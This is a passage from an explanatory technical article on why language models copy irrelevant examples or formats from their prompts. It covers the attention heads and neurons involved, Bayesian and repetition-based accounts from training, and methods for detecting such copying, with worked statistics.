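| Rank of correct token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

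With all heads on, the distractor raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24, enough to move the token from 1,757th to 38th in the vocabulary. With the 36 heads turned off, the distractor raised that logit by only 0.14.

The correct token ranked first on average in every condition. Even with the distractor present and all attention heads active, the margin of 7.69 makes the correct token about 2,200 times as probable as the distracting one. The experiment therefore measures a tendency to copy that almost never changed the model's first choice.

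The distractor also raised the logit of the correct token, probably because a sentence about one capital makes it clearer that the answer should also be a capital. Switching off the heads removed most of the distracting token's gain but kept the correct token's gain, so the margin between the two tokens ended up wider than it was without a distractor.

In one case the correct answer had a much smaller lead. After the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model had to name the capital of Nigeria. The first token of "Abuja" ranked first, only 0.86 ahead of Berlin in second place, and Moscow ranked fourth. With the heads turned off, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Berlin did not appear in the prompt, so these heads can also promote words that the model associates with the context.

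A gain of 4.24 would matter far more when two options start close together, like the tokens "2026" and "14" in the earlier date example.

### Does each relation have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 15 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the colour of a fruit. They found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind, and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular kinds of fact or task. Switching off the capital-city heads lowered scores on spelling correction and translation from examples by at most about 3%.

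Zheng and Shi (2026) challenge this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They used the same kind of search on 19 relations in four families: associations (such as countries and capitals), attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. They put a true statement of the same type before each question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is".

They measured the harm done by the added statement with the attack drop, which is the margin without the statement minus the margin with it:

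$$D = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{attacked}}$$

To measure how much of the harm an intervention undoes, they used the normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{attacked, heads off}} - M_{\text{attacked}}}{D}$$

A recovery of 0 means switching off the heads did nothing, and 1 means it reversed the whole drop. Recovery can exceed 1. In the capital-city averages from Niu's team, the drop is 10.76 − 7.69 = 3.07 and the gain is 13.20 − 7.69 = 5.51, so the recovery is about 1.8.

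Zheng and Shi counted only questions for which the model preferred the right answer without the added statement and the drop was at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test questions. They then switched off 80 heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing them in different ways:

| Where the 80 heads came from | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| A relation in another family | 0.84 |
| Another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
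| The same relation | 1.40 |
| A mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Random choice | −0.09 |

Heads from another family recovered most of the loss, which would be unlikely if each relation had its own separate mechanism. Heads from the same relation worked better, so part of the mechanism seems to be specific to the relation. The advantage of belonging to the same family was small, at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.24) after adjusting for how easy each relation is to repair.

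The mixture's high score is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because it included every relation in the test. But 75 of the mixture's 80 heads also appeared in at least one of the sets found for a single relation. Heads that rarely appeared in those sets had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08. The overall pattern was the same in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The recovery figures may overstate what these heads contribute to entrainment, because setting a head's output to zero puts the network in a state it would not normally reach. In a gentler test on 100 questions, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs with those from a run without the added statement. This recovered 60% of the loss, while zeroing recovered more than 100%.

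Overall, the results suggest a common set of heads, with smaller additions for particular relations. This is compatible with the different but partly overlapping sets that Niu's team found. However, both studies looked only at whether heads are shared between kinds of fact. Neither tested whether the heads that promote "Tokyo" also promote a slash or an extra field.

Switching off the shared heads did not impair the model's ability to complete ordinary facts. But when the model had to learn an invented mapping from examples, the share of questions with the right answer among its ten most probable tokens fell from 67% to 61%. Switching off heads to prevent unwanted copying could therefore make a model slightly worse at learning from examples.

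### Copying whole sentences

A reply usually has more than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more probable an entire sentence becomes when it has appeared in the prompt. For example, they placed "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and calculated the probability that a model would reply with the same sentence. They tested 26 models from seven families, using facts and opinion survey questions.

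A repeated sentence became more probable even when it was false. In the six models examined most closely, the average log-probability per token of a repeated factual sentence rose by 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as probable on average.

This measure probably includes induction as well as entrainment. The software calculates the probability of "France" after giving the model the preceding words, "Paris is part of". Those words match the earlier sentence, so induction heads have a cue for every token after the first.

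For each of the six models, Liu and Chu ran a separate mask search for each of 16 relations. They called a head shared if at least eight of the searches had switched it off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table gives the average effect of switching off different groups:

| Heads off | Rise in log-probability of the sentence | Change in accuracy without context | Change in accuracy with context |
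|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Heads for the relation in question | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The shared heads account for about half of the effect, which agrees with Zheng and Shi's picture of a common core with specific additions.

Adding a true but irrelevant sentence had lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off the heads for each relation removed nearly all the measured entrainment but recovered only 1.4 of those 16.8 percentage points. Switching them off may itself have lowered accuracy, or the sentence may have harmed the answers in some way besides making itself more probable.

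Larger models were somewhat less prone to repeat a sentence from the context. In the Qwen3 family, the increase for opinion statements fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. For false factual statements, however, the increase grew slightly with size.

Larger models also gave a bigger boost to new sentences that resembled the context. Liu and Chu suggest that these models rely less on repeating tokens and more on general features such as topic or style. If that is right, a larger model might repeat an example's exact words less often but still imitate its style. Their experiments did not separate style from topic, so this remains an interpretation.

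### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Copying a distracting word can make the right answer less probable just because probabilities must add up to 1. But irrelevant text can also lower the right answer's own logit. In an example from Kukreja and colleagues, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although that sentence suggests no other city. A related sentence about the capital of France raises it by 1.8.

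To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the right answer than they did without it. They call these intrusion heads. They then split each head's output into two parts:

$$o = P + U$$

$P$ comes from the irrelevant text, and $U$ comes from everything else, including the question. $P$ promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because $U$ had become weaker.

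A head's attention weights always sum to 1, which helps explain this. If a head puts 40% of its attention on the irrelevant text, only 60% is left for the question and the other tokens. Blocking the head's access to the irrelevant text removes $P$ and divides the remaining weights by 0.6 so that they sum to 1 again, which makes the question's contribution about 1.67 times as large.

Kukreja's team blocked this access in about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to irrelevant text on four tasks, including Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems. The models largely kept the benefit of useful context. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also handle useful information, recovered only 30%.

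None of the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores was an entrainment head. This fits the small accuracy gains in Liu and Chu's experiment, since suppressing the heads that promote a distractor may not restore the support that the right answer has lost. A demonstration might similarly weaken a written instruction by drawing attention away from it, but the researchers did not test instructions.

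### Wrong answers that appear in late layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied at which layers misleading examples take effect. They gave models demonstrations with consistently wrong labels, such as "sport" for every vegetable. They then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

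In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect demonstrations. It then diverged sharply at a "critical layer". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with incorrect ones.

The researchers then switched off the late layers, or only some of their parts. These are the average accuracies over 14 datasets when all the demonstrations had wrong labels:

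| Model | Whole model | Late layers off | Only late attention heads off | Only late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads was as effective as removing the late layers entirely. Removing the late MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, made almost no difference. The late heads had evidently replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The effect was much smaller in GPT-2 XL and close to zero in GPT-NeoX.

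Some of these late heads behave like induction heads that match on meaning. For the input "beet", they attend to the labels of "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" in the demonstrations and promote the false label "sport". Switching off five of them in GPT-J reduced the gap between the model's accuracy with correct demonstrations and with incorrect ones by an average of 39%. The researchers chose these heads using a made-up task, but switching them off also helped on ordinary datasets.

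All the models are from 2023 or earlier, but researchers still use the idea that particular heads promote wrong answers. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) builds on this idea and looks separately at how a conflict between demonstrations arises in the network and how the network resolves it.

This explanation covers only the choice of label. "Sport" is one of the permitted labels, so a model that copies it still uses the right format.

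### Neurons linked to copying

Attention heads bring information to the current position, where the MLPs process it. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) looked for neurons, the small units inside a layer, that make copying more likely. They used prompts such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", in which the model has to work out that the number is a count of vowels. The right answer is 3, and they counted an answer of 1 or 2 as a copying error.

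To estimate each neuron's role, the researchers raised its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps. At each step, they measured how sensitive the gap between the copied answers and the right answer was to that neuron. They then permanently disabled, or pruned, the highest-scoring neurons in one layer. They pruned between 1% and 10% of the layer's neurons, using the percentage that worked best for vowel counting.

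The pruned models also did better on most other tasks, including capitalizing a letter, which is close to a formatting rule. With one example, pruning raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on this task from 24% to 53%. Pruning the same number of random neurons raised it to 34%, so some of the gain did not depend on which neurons were pruned. With four examples, the model was already at 100% and pruning made no difference.

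A wrong answer can match an example by chance, without being copied from it. Most words have only a few vowels, so a model that miscounts them will often give a number that is also in the prompt. Chance matches are less likely when the answer is a letter, because there are more possible answers.

Most of the detailed results come from small models, though Ali and colleagues also report gains for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Pruning also helped Mamba, a kind of language model without attention heads. A network evidently doesn't need attention to copy, though transformers may use it to bring copied information to the current position.

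### Does the evidence extend to formatting?

Most of this research measures the choice between two factual answers. Zheng and Shi kept only questions with single-token answers. The closest evidence on formatting comes from the head that matched templated lines and the task of capitalising letters. Applying the findings to field names, punctuation and layout is therefore an inference.

The inference is strongest for exact copying. Induction heads can copy random tokens, so they should also be able to copy a field name or a row of dashes. Entrainment is harder to extend to punctuation. A city name may appear only once in a prompt, but commas, colons and hyphens appear throughout it, including in the instruction. If the context already contains both a hyphen and a slash, entrainment should raise the logits of both.

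Exact copying also can't fully explain the wrong date in the invoice example, "14/03/2026". The token "14" comes from the new invoice, not the sample record, and the new invoice also contains the "2026" that should have come first. To make this mistake, the model has to pick up the order of day, month and year from the sample record and apply it to new numbers, which requires a looser match like the one in the templated lines.

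A mask search could test this with two prompts identical except for the style of the sample date. The margin would be the logit of "2026" minus the logit of "14" at the start of the new date. If switching off the shared heads from the factual experiments restored that margin, the same mechanism would probably be at work in formatting. Otherwise, a new search on the date prompts could look for a different set of heads.

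## Why would training produce a model that copies what it should ignore?

The heads that copy tokens develop during training, when the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which depends on the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p$$

The training loss does not distinguish between text that a model should follow and text that it should ignore. If copying lowers the average loss, the model will learn to copy, even though this causes errors when a prompt contains a stray example.

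### Repetition in ordinary text

Words repeat within a text far more often than chance would predict. Suppose a topical word appears in one text in 1,000. If its occurrences were independent, about one text in a million would contain it twice. According to *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020), Kenneth Church (2000) found that the real figure is about one in 2,000.

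Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same tendency in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

When a model raises the probability of a word that has already appeared, its loss can fall a lot if the word comes next and rise only slightly if it doesn't. Suppose a rare word has a probability of 0.0001, and the model raises this to 0.01 once the word has appeared. The loss falls by 4.6 whenever the word comes next and rises by only 0.01 whenever something else does. The change therefore reduces the average loss if the word comes next more than about once in 460 tokens. This may be why the distracting words in the experiments by Niu and colleagues became more probable but usually remained unlikely.

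Ordinary text also repeats its forms. A list of records, for example, usually keeps one date style even though the dates differ. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested how much such patterns matter by removing them from the training data of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models became significantly worse at in-context learning, and the patterns mattered more than exact repeats of word sequences.

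### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that every training document has a hidden type, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can work out the type from the first few sentences will predict the rest better.

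The same skill works on a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model can infer the biographical pattern and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In simplified form, its prediction is an average over the possible concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

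The last factor is the weight of each concept given the prompt, which changes with every new example. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. One assumption is that each example provides enough information to outweigh the unnatural joins in the prompt, such as the jump from "German" to another person's name.

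On this account, a stray example misleads the model because it is evidence about what kind of document the prompt is. In most training text, if one record has slashes in its date, the next record probably will too.

### Worked odds for a wrong format

The invoice prompt can be reduced to two hypotheses. Under $I$, the records follow the instructed format, and under $W$, they follow the wrong one. After $n$ examples $E_1, \dots, E_n$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the wrong format, treating the examples as independent:

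$$\frac{P(W \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(I \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(I)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid W)}{P(E_i \mid I)}$$

Suppose the instruction makes the right format a strong favourite, with prior odds of 99 to 1. Suppose also that a record with slashes is five times as likely under $W$ as under $I$. Each such record then multiplies the odds of the wrong format by 5:

| Off-format examples | Odds of the wrong format | Probability |
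|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99, or about 1.26 to 1 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 99 | 97% |

These hypothetical numbers show how a model can seem to follow an instruction and then suddenly stop. If the software always picks the more probable format, the output changes completely between the second example and the third.

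A constant factor of 5 per example can't be right for every model, though. A model that followed the instruction through ten contrary examples would need prior odds of almost 10 million to 1, and some models in Camassa and Shiller's conversations followed it through more than ten. Later examples probably count for less, because they mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with a formula for the log of the odds after $N$ examples:

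$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the weight of the first example, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other numbers from the illustration, the switch comes at the ninth example instead of the third.

### Evidence for the Bayesian account

Bigelow and colleagues tested the curve on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 sample answers to personality questions, written as, for example, a narcissist would answer them. Half of the matching answers were "yes" and half were "no", so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. Its behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. These data came from the same tasks, with a different strength of intervention on the model's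 internal state, so the result supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that the formula can predict the switching point in a new task.

Xie's team trained small models on artificial text with five hidden concepts. The models learned from examples in a prompt, and they learned better when the examples were longer or more numerous. This in-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt came from a concept absent from that text.

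The account also fits the finding by Long and colleagues that models learn a format nearly as well from examples with wrong labels as from examples with correct ones. A wrong label is still good evidence of what the answers in a document look like.

Random tokens are harder to explain. A random word in front of an unrelated question is not evidence about the answer, yet Niu and colleagues found that the word's logit rose. A defender of the account could add the hypothesis that the document repeats its own words, which would be reasonable because ordinary text often does. But if researchers can add a hypothesis after each surprising result, the account becomes difficult to refute.

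### Objections to the Bayesian account

The proof by Xie and colleagues applies to an ideal predictor and a particular kind of artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not establish that a model performs Bayesian inference on any natural-language prompt. In controlled tasks, however, small transformers can come close to the exact Bayesian predictions.

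Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the hypothesis based on a test that uses the model's own output. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and then invents more flips itself. The invented flips contain no new information, so on average they should not change its predictions, a requirement called the martingale property.

Most of the models passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they drifted more often over 100 flips. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their tests used simple synthetic data and models from 2024 or earlier, and they acknowledge that small errors can add up over a long sequence. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference in those models,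 but approximate Bayesian inference could still describe how a few examples change a format.

The drift may still affect formatting. If a model treats its own output as new evidence, one malformed reply could make another more likely, as happened with the failed tool calls in Gumaan's experiments.

Another objection is that a Bayesian predictor should give the same answer whatever order independent examples come in, but Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, trace order effects to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token is. They found that models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to simple observed frequencies, especially when there were few observations. They argue that models are roughly Bayesian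 on average over different orders, though not for any single order. A real prompt has only one order, so the invoice company could still end up with an unlucky one.

### Repeated pairs of tokens

Yan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that does not require the model to infer anything about the document. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 3% to almost 100%. Sequences of random words also became much more probable after ten repeats.

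To find the smallest unit that has this effect, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sequence in place and replaced all the others with new random tokens at each of 20 repetitions. When the two tokens were next to each other, their probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens came between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models. They call it token co-occurrence reinforcement. Each time two tokens appear together, the first becomes a stronger cue for the second.

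They then tested its role in formatting, using multiple-choice demonstrations for LLaMA-65B. When they masked the questions and option text, the model remained just as likely to answer with a letter from A to D. That probability fell sharply when they instead replaced the option letters and "Answer:" with equivalents. The model had evidently learned what an answer should look like from the repeated formatting tokens.

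The same effect can favour a wrong answer. With five balanced demonstrations, accuracy was 59.5% on questions whose correct answer was D and 64.4% on the others. When the answer to all five demonstrations was D, accuracy rose to 77.2% on the D questions and fell to 58.1% on the others.

A less obvious cue had a weaker effect. The researchers added a phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" to every test question, but only to demonstrations whose answer was D. With one demonstration, this raised accuracy on the D questions by 4 points and lowered it on the others by 2.5. With five demonstrations, the gain was half as large, although reinforcement alone should strengthen the link as the phrase and the letter appear together more often.

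In Camassa and Shiller's tests, most models had more trouble overriding fixed replies than varied ones. Reinforcement may also explain this difference, since a fixed reply strengthens the same link every time.

### Copy the nearest example or apply the rule?

In most tests, copying an example's pattern and understanding the rule behind it give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task where the answers differ. Each prompt defines a small invented language. In one such language, "big" adds the ending "-or" to a word, "one" adds "-um", and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings of the nearest example writes "wug-or-um".

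The main score compares the probabilities of these two answers:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}$$

Six of the 17 models scored at least 0.70, meaning they preferred the copied answer. Eight scored 0.30 or less, and three were in between. Five of the six copying models belong to Pythia, a family from 2023, so this doesn't mean that a third of current models copy. Size alone didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia 12B preferred the copied answer and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B preferred the correct one.

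The score also exaggerates how often a model would actually write the copied answer. Many models wrote a word with only one ending when they had to produce the answer themselves:

| Model | P(copy) | Wrote copied form | Wrote correct form | Wrote one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 13% | 1% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 47% | 3% | 33% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 5% | 6% | 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 4% | 30% | 63% |
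| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0% | 93% | 4% |

### How the preference changes during training

Yang and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in training. In each, they blocked the model's attention either to the misleading ending in the nearest example or to the requested value, here "many", and measured which block changed the choice of answer more.

Early in training, the misleading ending influenced the model more than the requested value did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. The model did not choose among four possible forms with better-than-chance accuracy until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it did not write the correct form at least 15% of the time until about 3.6 trillion. For a long period, then, the question influenced the model more than the nearest example did, but the model still could not construct the answer.

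Other models that learned the task mostly showed the same order, with some reversals during training. Only four of 16 other training runs ended clearly above chance. The timing also depends on the form of the task. When the prompts used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2 7B rose above chance at 143 billion training tokens.

The researchers then tried to change the preference with further training. For SmolLM2 1.7B, they replaced 3% of the training text with synthetic documents containing definitions of some endings, followed by questions about them. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. Natural passages that merely contained definitions had no such effect, even after a billion tokens.

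Discouraging copying did not help much. In a smaller model, a training penalty almost stopped ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training a model not to copy may not teach it what to write instead.

The improvement was narrow. Similar training on five larger models made them better at the invented languages but not at other tasks that involve combining rules. Different exercises, which had SmolLM2 apply definitions from rewritten real documents, raised its accuracy with made-up category labels by 4 to 18 points but left its accuracy on the invented languages unchanged. Models seem to learn the particular way of using a prompt that their training rewards.

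### Training with similar examples

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the examples a model sees during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They trained four models, mostly to translate from English, with up to five sample translations in the prompt. The samples were either random, similar to the sentence being translated, or a deliberate mixture. In the mixture, some prompts had only random samples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar sample among random ones. A few also included a paraphrase of the sentence with its correct translation.

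To measure blind copying, the researchers built prompts with a paraphrase of the test sentence and several unrelated samples, then shuffled the translations so that no sentence was paired with its own. A model that relies on similarity should output the translation next to the paraphrase. The copy score is the output's greatest overlap with any of the other translations.

The copy score fell during training with random or mixed samples but stayed higher with similar ones. Malu and colleagues call the probe a stress test, because no real prompt would look like it, and they say the increase in copying on real data may not be consistent. One of the "other" translations is also the correct translation of the test sentence, so a model that ignores the samples and translates well can appear to have copied. This should mainly inflate the scores of models that translate without relying on the samples,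 such as those trained with random ones, so it probably doesn't explain why the score stayed higher with similar samples.

Two models copied samples from ordinary prompts instead of translating the sentence they were given. One, trained with similar samples, was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil. It copied the sample translation of a sentence about a prison riot. The two English sentences shared only the word "Iraq". The other model was given a sentence about side effects in clinical trials and copied a Lithuanian sentence about the lactose in a tablet. The models trained on the mixture translated both sentences, though the Tamil version rendered the study group as journalists.

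Training with random samples reduced copying, but the models gradually stopped using helpful examples too, because irrelevant samples gave them no reason to learn to use any. Training only on relevant samples has the opposite problem, since a model never has to learn when to ignore one. A model needs a mixture of both to learn to tell them apart. Ordinary training text may also teach models too little about ignoring irrelevant material, since most of what appears earlier in a document is relevant to what follows.

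### What each account predicts

The Bayesian account and token reinforcement agree that more examples of a wrong format should make it more likely. They differ on other points:

| Case | Bayesian account | Token reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A random word in the prompt | No gain, unless the model expects documents to repeat themselves | The word becomes more likely |
| A familiar form with new content | The form carries over | No direct prediction, because the tokens differ |
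| A sample labelled as an error to avoid | Little or no influence | Its tokens still become more likely |

Both accounts are compatible with the evidence about attention heads, because they describe what a model predicts and the heads are part of how it makes those predictions. Induction and entrainment heads could produce token reinforcement, and the head that matched lines with the same template could help the model infer the type of document.

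In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues looked for both processes in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sequences of words from random walks on two networks, a grid and a ring, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. An induction head could predict the next word by copying earlier steps. But when both networks used the same words, the model's internal states contained separate maps of the grid and the ring, which simple copying would not be expected to produce.

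The researchers also moved internal states from a run on one network into a run on the other. This shifted the predictions towards the first network, including steps that had never appeared in the second run's context. They conclude that copying and inference about structure work together. The evidence for inference is not decisive, because those steps may have appeared in the first run's context, where an induction head could have copied them. Also, one of the paper's measures should fall as the internal map comes to match the network, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828.

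The two errors in the invoice record may therefore have different causes. Repetition alone could explain the word "paid", while the date format is more like the result of an inference about what kind of record the model is writing.

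## How can one tell that a model has copied from its context?

The word "paid" and the slashes in the invoice record both resemble the demonstration, but they could have other causes. The surest way to find out whether the model copied them is to change the demonstration and measure how the output changes, which anyone who can send prompts to the model can do. Token probabilities can reveal effects too small to show up in a few hundred outputs, and someone with access to the network itself can look for the parts that did the copying.

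### Removing or replacing an example

The simplest test is to remove one part of the prompt at a time and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) works through a case in which a model calculates how many hours some workers need to finish a puzzle. Its usual answer was 1. The researchers removed three parts of the prompt in turn and sampled five answers each time:

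| Part removed | Answers | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement to convert units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| The puzzle's size and the workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| An instruction to report less than the calculated value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

Nobody can solve the problem without the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds, yet removing them changed only one of the five answers. The model defaulted to a small number of hours, which usually matched its earlier answer by coincidence. Five samples are also too few for a firm conclusion, since one change in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

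The test can also miss a real cause when two examples share the unwanted feature. If two demonstrations have slashes in their dates, removing only one may not change the output. It helps to change all the examples with the feature at once as well as one at a time. False alarms are more likely when an example is deleted instead of replaced with a matched one.

In a long conversation, the model may already have repeated the error in its own replies. *TRACE* (2026) asked a language model to find the step at which an error entered an agent's work. On ten complex records of 14 or 15 steps, the model was right 40% of the time when it read the whole record at once and 20% when it judged each step separately. Steps that only passed on the faulty content looked like the step that introduced it. To test an early example in such a conversation, one has to change it and regenerate everything after it.

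### Planting a marker

Slashes in dates are common, so many would appear without any example. An unusual marker has a much lower background rate, which makes copying easier to detect. For the invoice prompt, the test could go like this:

1. Add a harmless marker to the demonstration, such as a line of three tildes after the record.
2. Make a control prompt that is identical except that the line has three plus signs.
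3. Take 400 different invoices, assign 200 at random to each prompt, and generate one record for each.
4. Count the outputs that contain a line of tildes.

Suppose the tildes appear in 36 of the 200 outputs with the marker and in 4 of the 200 control outputs. A few in the control group would not be surprising, since Markdown accepts tildes as well as backticks around a block of code. The rates are 18% and 2%, a difference of 16 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

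$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{200}} \approx 0.029$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 22 points. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

About 4 of the 36 outputs would probably have contained tildes without the example, so the example accounts for about 32. The test can't show which ones, because it measures how often tildes appear, not what caused them in any single output.

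The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Running ten invoices 20 times each would also give 200 outputs, but outputs from the same invoice tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. If the tester uses the same 200 invoices with both prompts, the analysis should compare each invoice's output under one prompt with its output under the other.

Finding no marker in 200 outputs doesn't rule out copying either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month would get about 150 bad records a month.

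Some false positives come from the choice of marker. A line of backticks would be a poor marker, since some models add backticks to almost every JSON record. Other false positives come from testing many features at once. With 20 features and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if the model copied nothing.

A test that uses a strange line of symbols as a marker can miss copying, mainly when the model ignores that line but would copy something more natural. An exact marker also can't detect a copied pattern with new content. To detect that, one could write the date in the demonstration in an unusual order, such as year, day, month. If the record for the invoice of 14 March then has "2026-14-03", the model must have copied the order, although the day and month are new.

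### Measuring overlap

Sometimes all that remains is a log of prompts and outputs, with no chance to run the model again. The usual measure is then the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the source:

$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{\text{sequences of } n \text{ words in the output that also occur in the source}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words in the output}}$$

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) compared the written reasoning of seven models with their prompts. With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20% (Claude) and 44% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-word sequences in the reasoning also appeared in the prompt. Many of these matches could be coincidence, but ten-word matches are much stronger evidence of copying. With a 64,000-token context, 53% of the ten-word sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning matched the prompt.

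Long matches can still be innocent if the task requires them. The two longest strings that the faulty invoice record shares with the demonstration are each 20 characters long:

```
{"invoice_number": "
0, "status": "paid"}
```

The upper string contains the field name that the instruction required, while the lower string contains the unwanted field. A program that checked only length would rate them equally suspicious.

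One remedy is to exclude shared text that has another explanation before counting the overlap. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) does this in a study of models that reproduce published books. The software marks every long run of words that an output shares with the book, unmarks the words that also match the instruction, and keeps only the runs that are still long enough. In the invoice task, the same procedure would discount text that appears in the instruction or the new invoice. A further baseline is the overlap between the output and a similar old record that was not in the prompt.

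The expected amount of copying depends on the task. In the dataset for *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), 10.6% of the prompts require verbatim copying, such as repeating a JSON record exactly, and 77.7% are open-ended requests in which copying is usually incidental and often undesirable. An overlap score that shows success on a verbatim copying task may therefore indicate a problem on an open-ended request.

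Word overlap detects copied formats poorly. The longest string shared by "14/03/2026" and "03/02/2026" is "/2026", and the year also appears in the new invoice, so only the slash suggests copying. Comparing structure works better. A program can list the field names in each record and replace every digit with a 9. The demonstration and the faulty record then both have a `status` field and a date of the form "99/99/9999", while the instruction specifies "9999-99-99" and no `status` field.

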